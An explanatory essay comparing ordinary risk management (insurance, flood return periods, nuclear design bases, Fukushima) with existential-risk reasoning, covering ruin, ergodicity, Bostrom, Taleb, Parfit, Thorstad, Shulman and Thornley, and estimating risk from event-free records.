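# Why existential-risk researchers plan for unprecedented worst cases, and how that differs from ordinary risk management

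## How ordinary risk management works and what existential risk means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He also claimed that the methods insurers, engineers and governments use to handle fires, floods and accidents do not work for a catastrophe that has never happened and that nobody could recover from. Those methods work well for ordinary risks, and the people who use them already know some of their limits.

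Ordinary risk management is the practice of estimating losses from records and models, setting a tolerable level, and correcting after failures.

### Frequencies, return periods and pools

Ordinary risk management describes a risk by its probability and its consequence, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If a house worth £200,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is £200 a year. The consequence here is the price of the house, and the probability comes from a base rate, which is how often that kind of event has occurred per year or per trial. To calculate the base rate, an analyst picks a reference class (the set of past cases to count, such as brick houses in one country over twenty years) and divides the number of fires by the combined number of years those houses stood, so the method requires a record of past fires.

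For natural hazards engineers usually turn the base rate upside down and speak of a return period, the average number of years between events of a given size or larger. An event with a return period of *T* years has a probability of 1/*T* in any one year. The wording misleads many people. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Floods*, warns that a "100-year flood" is simply a flood with a 1 per cent chance every year, and that two can come in consecutive years. If the years are independent of one another, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − 1/*T*)ⁿ, which gives these figures:

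| Return period | Chance in one year | Chance within 30 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100 years | 1% | 26% | 63% |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 14% | 39% |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 6% | 18% |

A house at the edge of the 100-year floodplain has about a one in four chance of flooding during a thirty-year mortgage.

Insurers use base rates to predict claims, and they pool many risks to make those predictions more accurate. Suppose 10,000 owners of £200,000 houses pay into one fund. The insurer expects ten fires a year, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of a little over three, so claims typically differ from the expected £2 million by about a third. With a million houses, the insurer expects 1,000 fires with a standard deviation of about 32, and the typical difference falls to 3 per cent. Each owner exchanges a small chance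 of ruin for a steady cost, although the risk of fire in each house stays the same.

Insurance works when losses are numerous, small relative to the pool, and roughly independent. Floods already strain it because one river can flood a whole town at once, so insurers spread their contracts over many regions and buy cover from other insurers. A catastrophe that struck everyone at once would meet none of these conditions, and there would be nobody outside the pool to pay the claims.

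### Three working standards

An estimate does not settle how much safety to buy. Somebody has to choose a level, and the choices in use are quite specific.

Insurance companies can also go broke, so European law requires them to hold capital against large losses. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, a company must have enough to cover its "value-at-risk" at 99.5 per cent confidence over one year, according to EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, the European insurance authority's text of the rule. Value-at-risk here means the loss that the company has a 99.5 per cent chance of staying below that year. Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024), a law firm's guide, explains that the company should survive everything except losses that come less than once in 200 years. Another article of the directive, on the website Better Regulation, applies the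 99.5 per cent level to each type of risk separately, then combines the results using correlation coefficients, which measure how far different kinds of loss tend to occur together.

Under this rule, about five in every 1,000 insurers that hold exactly the required capital should suffer a loss larger than that capital each year. The lawmakers therefore set a second, lower capital threshold, with what Skadden quotes as a "ladder of intervention" between the two, so that supervisors can step in while a company still has some capital left. The standard covers only "quantifiable" risks. It also relies on value-at-risk, which doesn't measure how far a loss could exceed the required capital, so a company that would exceed it by one euro can have the same requirement as one that would exceed it by ten billion.

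The 100-year flood is a standard of the same type. In the 1960s the US government made it the basis of the National Flood Insurance Program, as a compromise between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation. Hydrologists estimate its height from the record of past peak flows. USGS asks for at least ten years of data, preferably many more, and revises the estimate after new floods or when people dam the river and build on its banks. In *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, USGS describes 98 years of floods on the Embarras River in Illinois, where the gaps between "10-year" floods ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about 10. A record of that length contains perhaps ten floods of the 10-year size and, on average, one of the 100-year size. Hydrologists therefore estimate the size of the 100-year flood mostly by extending a curve fitted to smaller floods.

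Nuclear engineers instead start from a list of accidents that a plant must withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis accident* defines such an accident as one that a facility must withstand without losing the systems that keep the public safe. A plant's "design basis" is the whole set of such assumptions, or the "reference bounds of design" in the US Department of Energy's *Design Basis*. Accidents outside these bounds are possible, but designers did not fully consider them because they "were judged to be too unlikely", according to the archived glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents*. Analysts still study them to learn what a design can withstand. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the bounds included a tsunami of 5.5 metres, the height that the seawalls could stop, and eight hours without mains or generator power, the time that the batteries could supply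 the plant.

### Fukushima and the learning loop

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck off the coast of Japan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes what followed in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started when the site lost its outside power, as the designers had intended. About forty minutes later a first wave of 4 to 5 metres arrived, and the seawalls held it back. A second wave came ten minutes after that, ran up to 14 or 15 metres and flooded the site. Five of the six units lost all generator power, and three of those lost their batteries as well. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

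The designers had based the height of the walls mainly on historical earthquake records and evidence of recent tsunamis in Japan. Japanese scientists knew that the trench off the coast often produced earthquakes of about magnitude 8 and did not consider a magnitude 9 off Fukushima credible. The earthquake that occurred there was unprecedented in the local record, but Chile in 1960, Alaska in 1964 and Sumatra in 2004 had each had one above magnitude 9.

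The plant's operator had also run a trial calculation, based on a 2002 earthquake model, which gave flood levels similar to those that eventually came. It was still evaluating the result in March 2011 and had built nothing further in response. So a lack of information was only part of the problem. The operator had not acted on a model's estimate that had no local flood to support it.

The correction then began, and by 2014 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety were reporting upgrades at their own plants: more ways to survive a long loss of power and cooling, new assessments of natural hazards at each site, better-protected emergency control centres, and plans for events that hit several reactors together. The IAEA concluded more generally that relying mainly on historical data is not enough to set a design basis. Fukushima Daiichi had itself benefited from an earlier correction of this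 kind. After a 2007 earthquake affected another Japanese nuclear plant, Fukushima Daiichi got an emergency building with its own backup power, designed to withstand strong shaking. It opened in July 2010, and staff ran the accident response from it eight months later.

Four years after the accident, many evacuees still lived away from home. But engineers and regulators were still there to learn from it, and they had other reactors to improve. The episode also shows that people who manage ordinary risks do more than count past events. They postulate accidents, run models, and know that records are short. Even so, they can nearly always rely on having another chance after a failure.

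### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom classifies risks by scope and intensity, with probability as a third dimension, and defines existential risks as those that are both global and terminal. Scope can be personal, local or global. An "endurable" risk may do enormous damage, but the victims can recover or find ways to cope, whereas a "terminal" risk kills or permanently cripples them. Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable.

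A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible, but he classed both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He classed a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan the same way, although it might well be terminal for the cities under attack.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divided the grid more finely. Its widest scope is now "pan-generational", meaning that a risk affects all or almost all future generations. Existential risks combine this scope with "crushing" severity, which covers death and any permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. He then sorted existential catastrophes into four classes: humanity dies out early; it survives but stagnates for ever below the technology it could have reached; it reaches that technology in a form so badly and irreparably flawed that little of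 value comes of it; or it begins well and later ruins its prospects. Extinction is only one of the four classes, and it has to be early, because a humanity that realised most of its potential and ended only when it reached the physical limits of the universe would count as a success.

The last two classes require a judgement about what is valuable, so people with different values will disagree about some cases. Even the descriptive part of the definition is open to dispute. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the loss should be a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If civilisation collapsed and had a one in ten chance of recovery, people might still regain everything, but most of the future's expected value would be lost. The collapse would not yet be an existential catastrophe on the first definition, but it probably would be on the second.

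Global catastrophic risk is a broader and looser term for a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, note that wars and plagues have brought death and destruction on this scale more than once, so there is a record of such catastrophes, though a thin one. By contrast, Bostrom told Global Policy, the journal that published his 2013 paper, that "existential risk is something that has never happened in all of human history." Even the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on a graph of world population, he observed in that paper.

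### Why Bostrom thought ordinary methods would fail

In 2002 Bostrom gave four reasons why existential risks make ordinary risk management ineffective:

1. There is no trial and error. A society cannot wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn, so it has to foresee new threats and bear the cost of preventing them in advance.
2. Other hazards shaped our institutions, moral norms and fears. People learned to handle dangerous animals, epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by living through them repeatedly, and a reaction trained on those may be badly out of proportion to a danger that no one has met.
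3. A reduction in existential risk is a global public good, and markets tend to supply too little of such goods.
4. The harm reaches future generations. How much this adds depends on whether, and how steeply, one discounts benefits that come later.

The third reason is that existential safety is what economists call a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Suppose a programme costs £10 billion and brings the world £100 billion worth of safety. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people could afford the programme but would receive only £4 billion of the benefit, so it declines if it considers only its own interest. Every other country of similar size reasons the same way, and a programme worth ten times its cost is never built. Bostrom added in 2013 that existential safety is harder to fund than most public goods, because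 most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet and cannot pay. Even a world government that acted for all living people would capture only a small part of the value.

The free-rider problem leads to too little protection, but it does not stop a rich country from acting when its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. Bostrom pointed out that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole planet, and NASA was already tracking near-Earth objects when he wrote his first paper.

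The first of these reasons separates existential risks from everything the Fukushima engineers dealt with. It is close to true by definition, because if people could learn from an event and do better next time, the event was not existential. The second reason is a conjecture about psychology and institutions, which is plausible but hard to test on an event that has not occurred. The other two reasons, the undersupply of public goods and the interests of future people, make existential risks harder to manage and more important, but they do not make them a separate kind of risk. Public goods are also undersupplied in climate policy and the control of ordinary epidemics, and storing nuclear waste also affects future people.

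It applies only to the catastrophe itself, though. Lesser disasters, accidents and near misses can come first, and people can learn from those. Bostrom, for example, thought that the measures that contain limited epidemics would also reduce the existential risk from pandemics. How much of the total danger comes with this sort of warning is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between hazards.

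The proactive approach also has dangers. Bostrom conceded in 2013 that few institutions can reliably act on foresight, and that governments could use speculative threats to justify aggression, costly security bureaucracies or the loss of civil liberties. He thought clumsy attempts at prevention could even increase existential risk.

### What "worst case" can mean

Much confusion about planning for the worst comes from three different uses of the phrase.

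"Worst case" can mean the worst conceivable outcome, but nobody can build for that, because a scenario can always be made worse. It can also mean the worst outcome that informed people still judge plausible, as in the "reasonable worst case" of the British government's risk register, or the limit that engineers build for, known as the design basis. Fukushima was built for a wave of 5.5 metres. The worst plausible wave, according to the operator's own trial calculation, was close in height to the one that came, and the worst conceivable wave was higher than either.

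Confusing these meanings of "worst case" causes problems. If officials assume that the worst event their defenses were built to withstand is the worst plausible one, they stop considering anything more severe. If critics hear "worst plausible" as "worst conceivable", they dismiss a realistic scenario as fantasy. Existential-risk researchers mostly mean the worst plausible event when they ask for worst-case planning, and they often object that ordinary planners rely on the historical record to decide what is plausible.

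People also plan for events they do not expect. The owner of the £200,000 house insures it despite being 99.9 per cent sure that it will not burn this year. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss, multiplied by its size, exceeds the precaution's cost. If the loss is large enough, this can be true even at a very low probability. Bostrom uses the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Someone who cannot tell has good reason to stay out, without believing that there is a lion. Even if the cave turns out to be empty, the decision was sound given what the person knew.

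### Unprecedented does not mean improbable

Many existential-risk researchers do not think the total risk is small, although some of their arguments concern tiny probabilities. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that even 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention. In 2013 he called estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the century "fairly typical" among those who had looked into it, and cited an informal poll of experts on global catastrophic risks that gave a median of 19 per cent for human extinction before 2100. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used a discount rate that assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century.

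These figures are judgements and assumptions, not measurements. Bostrom said that the typical estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement and that the people polled may not represent experts at large. The figure in the Stern Review was an assumption made for another purpose. The figures do show that the researchers believe the danger is unprecedented and fairly likely.

An unprecedented event can be likely or impossible. In early July 1945 no one had ever set off an atomic bomb, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project had good reason to think they were about to. Some of them had also worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which later physics showed to be impossible. Neither event had happened before, so telling the likely one from the impossible one required understanding the mechanisms involved. Bostrom similarly separates natural hazards from those created by new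 technology. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, and he therefore thinks they are unlikely to end it in the next hundred. He calls the hazards from new technology "threats we have no track record of surviving", and humanity's long survival is no evidence of how dangerous they are.

The researchers' estimates of 10 to 20 per cent over a hundred years are equivalent to a steady risk of about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year, or a return period of roughly 450 to 950 years. Even the upper figure is less than half the yearly risk of 0.5 per cent that European law accepts of a single insurance company losing its required capital.

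## Why a loss that cannot be recovered changes the reasoning

A 1-in-200 yearly chance of existential catastrophe would be much harder to accept than the same chance of an insurer losing its capital, and the size of the loss is only part of the reason.

If 200 insurers each have a 1-in-200 chance of failing in any year, on average one fails each year. The others take over its customers and pay their claims, regulators find out what went wrong, and new companies open. After a century, about a hundred companies have failed, and people can still insure their houses. A single world with the same yearly risk has a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving one year and about a 61 per cent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of surviving a hundred. In the other 39 per cent of cases, no other world can take over as the remaining insurers did.

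Insurers and probability theorists call a loss "ruin" if whoever bears it cannot continue or recover. A gambler who has lost everything cannot win it back, because he has nothing left to bet.

Yearly risks that sound small add up over the periods that matter to a civilisation:

| Yearly risk of ruin | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
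| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

### Two kinds of average

An ensemble average is calculated over many cases at one moment, and a time average over one case at many moments. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024), a paper on the economics of insurance, explains that many statistical methods assume the two are equal in the long run. Systems where this is true are called "ergodic", and the paper argues that most real systems are not ergodic.

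Its simple example is a coin toss in which the gambler reinvests everything. Heads raises her stake by 50 per cent and tails cuts it by 40 per cent. Across a large crowd of gamblers, the average stake grows by 5 per cent a toss and is about 130 times its starting size after a hundred tosses, but only because a few extremely lucky players hold the average up. A gambler who keeps playing gets roughly as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after a hundred tosses she typically has about half of one per cent of what she started with.

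*Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses the average over many cases to advise a single bearer of risk. That average can be a good guide when there are many similar cases, as there are for an insurer of houses. Otherwise, in the paper's words, it "assumes an infinite number of parallel universes".

Expected values are still useful for a single choice. The owner of one house, for example, can multiply the chance of a fire by the damage it would do. But it is a mistake to treat ruin as one more bad year that good years will average out, because ruin prevents those good years from happening.

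### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, went further and argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin at all. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some harms ruin the whole system that bears them. Such a harm is an "absorbing barrier", a state that a process can enter but never leave.
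2. Anyone who accepts a small risk of ruin and survives has the same reason to accept it again. With enough repetitions, ruin becomes almost certain.
3. The size of a harm depends on how much it destroys and for how long. Ruin lasts for ever, so its harm is infinite.
4. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.
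5. Evidence of ruin arrives only with the ruin itself, so nobody can wait for it.

"The Precautionary Principle," a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, concludes that society should refuse an action that might ruin it until scientists are nearly certain the action is safe. The paper applies this rule only to harm that can spread worldwide. It argues that small-scale nuclear power is exempt because accidents stay local and scientists have studied them extensively. It argues that the rule does apply to genetically modified crops because they can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control. Whether the paper is right about the crops depends on whether they could in fact do irreversible damage worldwide, which the logic of ruin cannot settle.

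The arithmetic in the second step is sound if the risk per exposure stays the same. If each exposure carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 1 per cent after a hundred exposures, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 99 per cent after about 46,000. But if the risk falls fast enough, the total never approaches certainty. A world whose yearly risk starts at 0.5 per cent and halves every fifty years has about a 70 per cent chance of avoiding ruin for ever. Taleb and his colleagues want people to treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. The arithmetic supports reducing such a risk, but it doesn't justify treating it as inevitable if people run it only once or can steadily reduce it.

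I find no such rescue for the infinite harm in the third step.

The future of life on Earth is very long but probably finite, and treating its loss as an infinite harm would make it impossible to compare options. Bostrom points out that humanity cannot reduce existential risk to zero, because a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy could reach Earth at any moment. Every option would then have infinite expected harm, including banning a technology that might have prevented some other catastrophe. Taleb and his colleagues avoid this problem by treating some natural risks as practically zero, arguing that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But that treats a small enough probability as zero, which the fourth step was supposed to rule out. If ruin is enormously bad but finite, a lower probability of it is better than a higher one, so people can compare their options.

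### How much trial and error remains

The fifth step, that evidence comes too late, repeats Bostrom's point about trial and error. Both points are limited because near misses and smaller disasters can provide evidence before an unrecoverable loss.

Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that nuclear weapons have existed for a single human lifetime, and the record already includes the Cuban Missile Crisis and many declassified accidents and false alarms. Researchers can count such crises and then estimate how likely one is to end in war, but they have to judge how close each one came. Shulman and Thornley cite Martin Hellman's estimate that the yearly risk of a US–Russian nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban one is between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent, a 25-fold range.

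Pathogens have escaped from laboratories, so containment can fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill large numbers of people with biological agents but lacked the skill, so the motive exists. COVID-19 reached almost every community on Earth. These events show where defences are weak, but not how a pathogen engineered to be both very contagious and very deadly would behave.

Governments do not always act on such lessons. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. Shulman and Thornley found that its funding for preventing future pandemics had risen little since, even though COVID-19 had killed more than 1.2 million Americans. Congress removed $2.7 billion for this purpose from one bill before passing it. By contrast, regulators in many countries improved their reactors within three years of the Fukushima accident.

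People get practice in handling large wars and epidemics from smaller ones. They would get no such practice with a technology whose first visible harm was global.

### Parfit's comparison and 10¹⁶ lives

Compounding makes ruin likely over time, and a separate argument concerns how bad ruin would be. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree.

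Parfit was thinking of the future that extinction would prevent. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction might cut off nearly all of civilisation's history. If deaths were all that mattered, most people would be right, because with 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more.

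A 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, which Shulman and Thornley report, supports his guess about public opinion. Only 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Perhaps many people don't think about the distant future unless someone brings it up, although such a prompt also encourages a particular answer.

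Bostrom put a number on the loss. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, they live 10¹⁸ years between them, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. He considered this conservative, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. (Whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities of such huge values is a separate dispute.)

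The moral assumptions are more open to dispute than the physical ones, which are modest. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person would exist anyway. Many people reject the last assumption because someone who never exists cannot miss anything. Bostrom also mentions views that don't depend on adding up the value of lives, such as the philosopher Robert Adams's idea that humanity's future is a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Such views can make extinction a special kind of loss, but they don't produce a figure like 10¹⁶.

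### Would survivors rebuild?

Parfit's ranking also depends on whether the survivors of the 99 per cent war would rebuild civilisation. Let *F* be the value of the future and *q* the probability that they rebuild. The expected loss in going from peace to the 99 per cent war is 7.92 billion lives plus (1 − *q*)*F*. Going from that war to one that kills everyone adds an expected loss of 80 million lives plus *qF*. If *F* is vastly larger than the value of everyone now alive, the second step is worse only when *q* is above about one half. Someone who shares Parfit's values but thinks a collapse would probably be permanent should therefore disagree with his ranking.

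Few writers on this subject think a collapse of civilisation would be permanent. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post about his research, thinks survivors would probably rebuild. Bostrom thinks that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain what would prevent recovery. He doubts that civilisation could rise and fall for ever, because the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. Each new cycle would also give humanity another chance to escape the pattern or die out.

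The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which Shulman and Thornley use, imply similar confidence in recovery. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 per cent and the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent, so he expects humanity to lose its long-term potential in roughly one in fifty such wars. Shulman and Thornley add that a war humanity could recover from might still leave it more exposed to the next danger. These are all judgements, because nobody has watched a global civilisation collapse. If they are right, even a war that killed billions would usually leave people who could rebuild and learn from it.

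### Persistent risk shortens the future

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives also depends on humanity surviving every later danger. In *High risk, low reward*, the paper behind his post, Thorstad calculates the expected value of the future if the risk persists. His simplest model, taken from Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, that equals the value of four centuries, or about 4 billion lives with Bostrom's population of a billion.

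If somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of getting through the century rises by *f* × *r*. Getting through it is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus the expected value of the later ones. Multiplying the two gives *fv*, because *r* cancels out. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, and removing this century's risk completely is worth one century. When the risk is higher, the same fractional reduction is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is shorter on average.

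Taleb and his colleagues argue from the same compounding that nobody should run such risks at all, whereas in Thorstad's model compounding makes avoiding just one of them less valuable.

He then relaxes the assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth half the present century. If the value grows with the square of the number, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Even cutting the risk in every future century by 10 per cent is worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk starts at 20 per cent. The values are much larger when the risk is low. With squared growth and a risk of 0.2 per cent per century, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth almost 50,000 centuries.

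The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which many attribute to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and the risk will drop to a low level if it gets through the present period. A cut in today's risk then has a chance of delivering a long and safe future. Its value is roughly *f* × *r*, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. Thorstad calculates what a 10 per cent cut would be worth, in present centuries, if the risk is 20 per cent per century until the danger passes:

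| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. He compares two people who face a 20 per cent daily chance of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have. An expected future of a billion years, the length in Bostrom's calculation, would require a risk of about one in ten million per century.

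Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details of how this would happen or make people so much safer. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. An engineered disease could also travel between planets with the settlers. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

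Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a rich society should shift its spending towards safety until the risk is close to zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most existential-risk researchers blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, and they may not.

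Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists some evidence that rich countries have been making this shift. Health has taken a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. This evidence is only correlational, and it concerns dangers that regularly hurt people. A society could become very good at reducing those dangers while neglecting one that had never hurt anyone.

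The time of perils remains a hypothesis, and the claim that reducing risk has astronomical value depends on it, at least for people who believe the present risk is high. Thorstad's argument weakens the claim that reducing risk is worthwhile much less. In his simplest model, cutting risk by 10 per cent is still worth a tenth as much as a century of all human life, and he accepts that such work may be quite valuable.

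### The interests of people now alive

Shulman and Thornley leave the distant future out of their main calculation. They consider only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people and combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for advanced AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

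They propose a package of measures for the US government that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They project a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect the package to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

- With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
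- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. These figures exclude lives saved in other countries.

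The method is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and its weak point is the probability estimate. Under the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. If the true risk were ten times lower, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even. They support the expected reduction with a thought experiment in which, they think, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds like ours. That may well be true, but nobody can check it against a historical record.

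The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because there is a record of past pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. It would therefore be worth paying up to $32 billion a year to lower the yearly probability of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. The proposed measures cost less than that, and Shulman and Thornley think they would lower the probability by more. The measures would also offer some protection against a pandemic worse than any on record.

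Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that funded every measure passing this test would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that cared above all about the distant future. The most effective measures would pass, leaving less risk for further measures to reduce. For example, if safer research halves the chance that an engineered pathogen gets out, a warning network can prevent only half as many disasters.

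Refuges are the main exception. A well-supplied shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild would save very few of the people now alive, so it is hard to justify by their safety alone. Its value lies almost entirely in turning a permanent loss into one that humanity could recover from. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. A contribution of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges.

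## What a record without a catastrophe can show

Shulman and Thornley took their probabilities from Ord's judgement, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Insurers usually divide events by years, which gives zero for anything that has never happened and is plainly wrong for nuclear war. But years without an event are also data, and two old statistical rules use them to estimate risk.

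### The rule of three and Laplace's rule

Suppose the brakes on a new kind of lift have worked for 1,000 days without a failure. If they had a 1 per cent chance of failing each day, a run that long would have only a 0.004 per cent chance of happening, so that failure rate is hard to believe. If the daily chance were 0.1 per cent, a clean run would happen 37 per cent of the time, so that rate is plausible. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run has a 5 per cent chance. It is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the chance of the event per trial and *n* is the number of trials without one. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for small *p* the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the lift, it is about 0.3 per cent a day.

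This is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far below it. The "95 per cent" means that any failure rate above 0.3 per cent would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty, which is different from a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. An engineer who knew that the brakes came from a faulty batch could still suspect a higher rate after the same 1,000 days.

Calculating the probability of a failure tomorrow requires a "prior", an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the record began. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every rate between 0 and 100 per cent was equally likely. With this uniform prior, the chance of an event in the next trial, after *n* trials without one, is 1/(*n* + 2), which gives the lift a 1 in 1,002 chance of failing tomorrow. The chance of getting through *m* more trials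 without an event is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). When the record is short, the result depends mostly on the prior. With no trials at all, Laplace's rule gives every event a probability of one half, however implausible the event is.

### Two records of very different length

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and no natural disaster has wiped it out. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the annual risk of natural extinction is 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. That is roughly 0.15 per cent a century, far below the 10 to 20 per cent that Bostrom called typical of estimates of total existential risk.

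All-out nuclear war has a much shorter record. Nobody has fought one in the 81 years since 1945, which gives a bound of 3/81, or 3.7 per cent a year. A wide range of risks fits this record:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
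| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The peace since 1945 is good evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent. It is weak evidence for choosing between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and almost none for choosing between 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. Yet a war within a century is more likely than not if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and almost certainly won't happen if it is 0.01 per cent. Hellman estimates the risk of a war arising from a crisis like the Cuban one at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year, and both ends of that range fit the record well.

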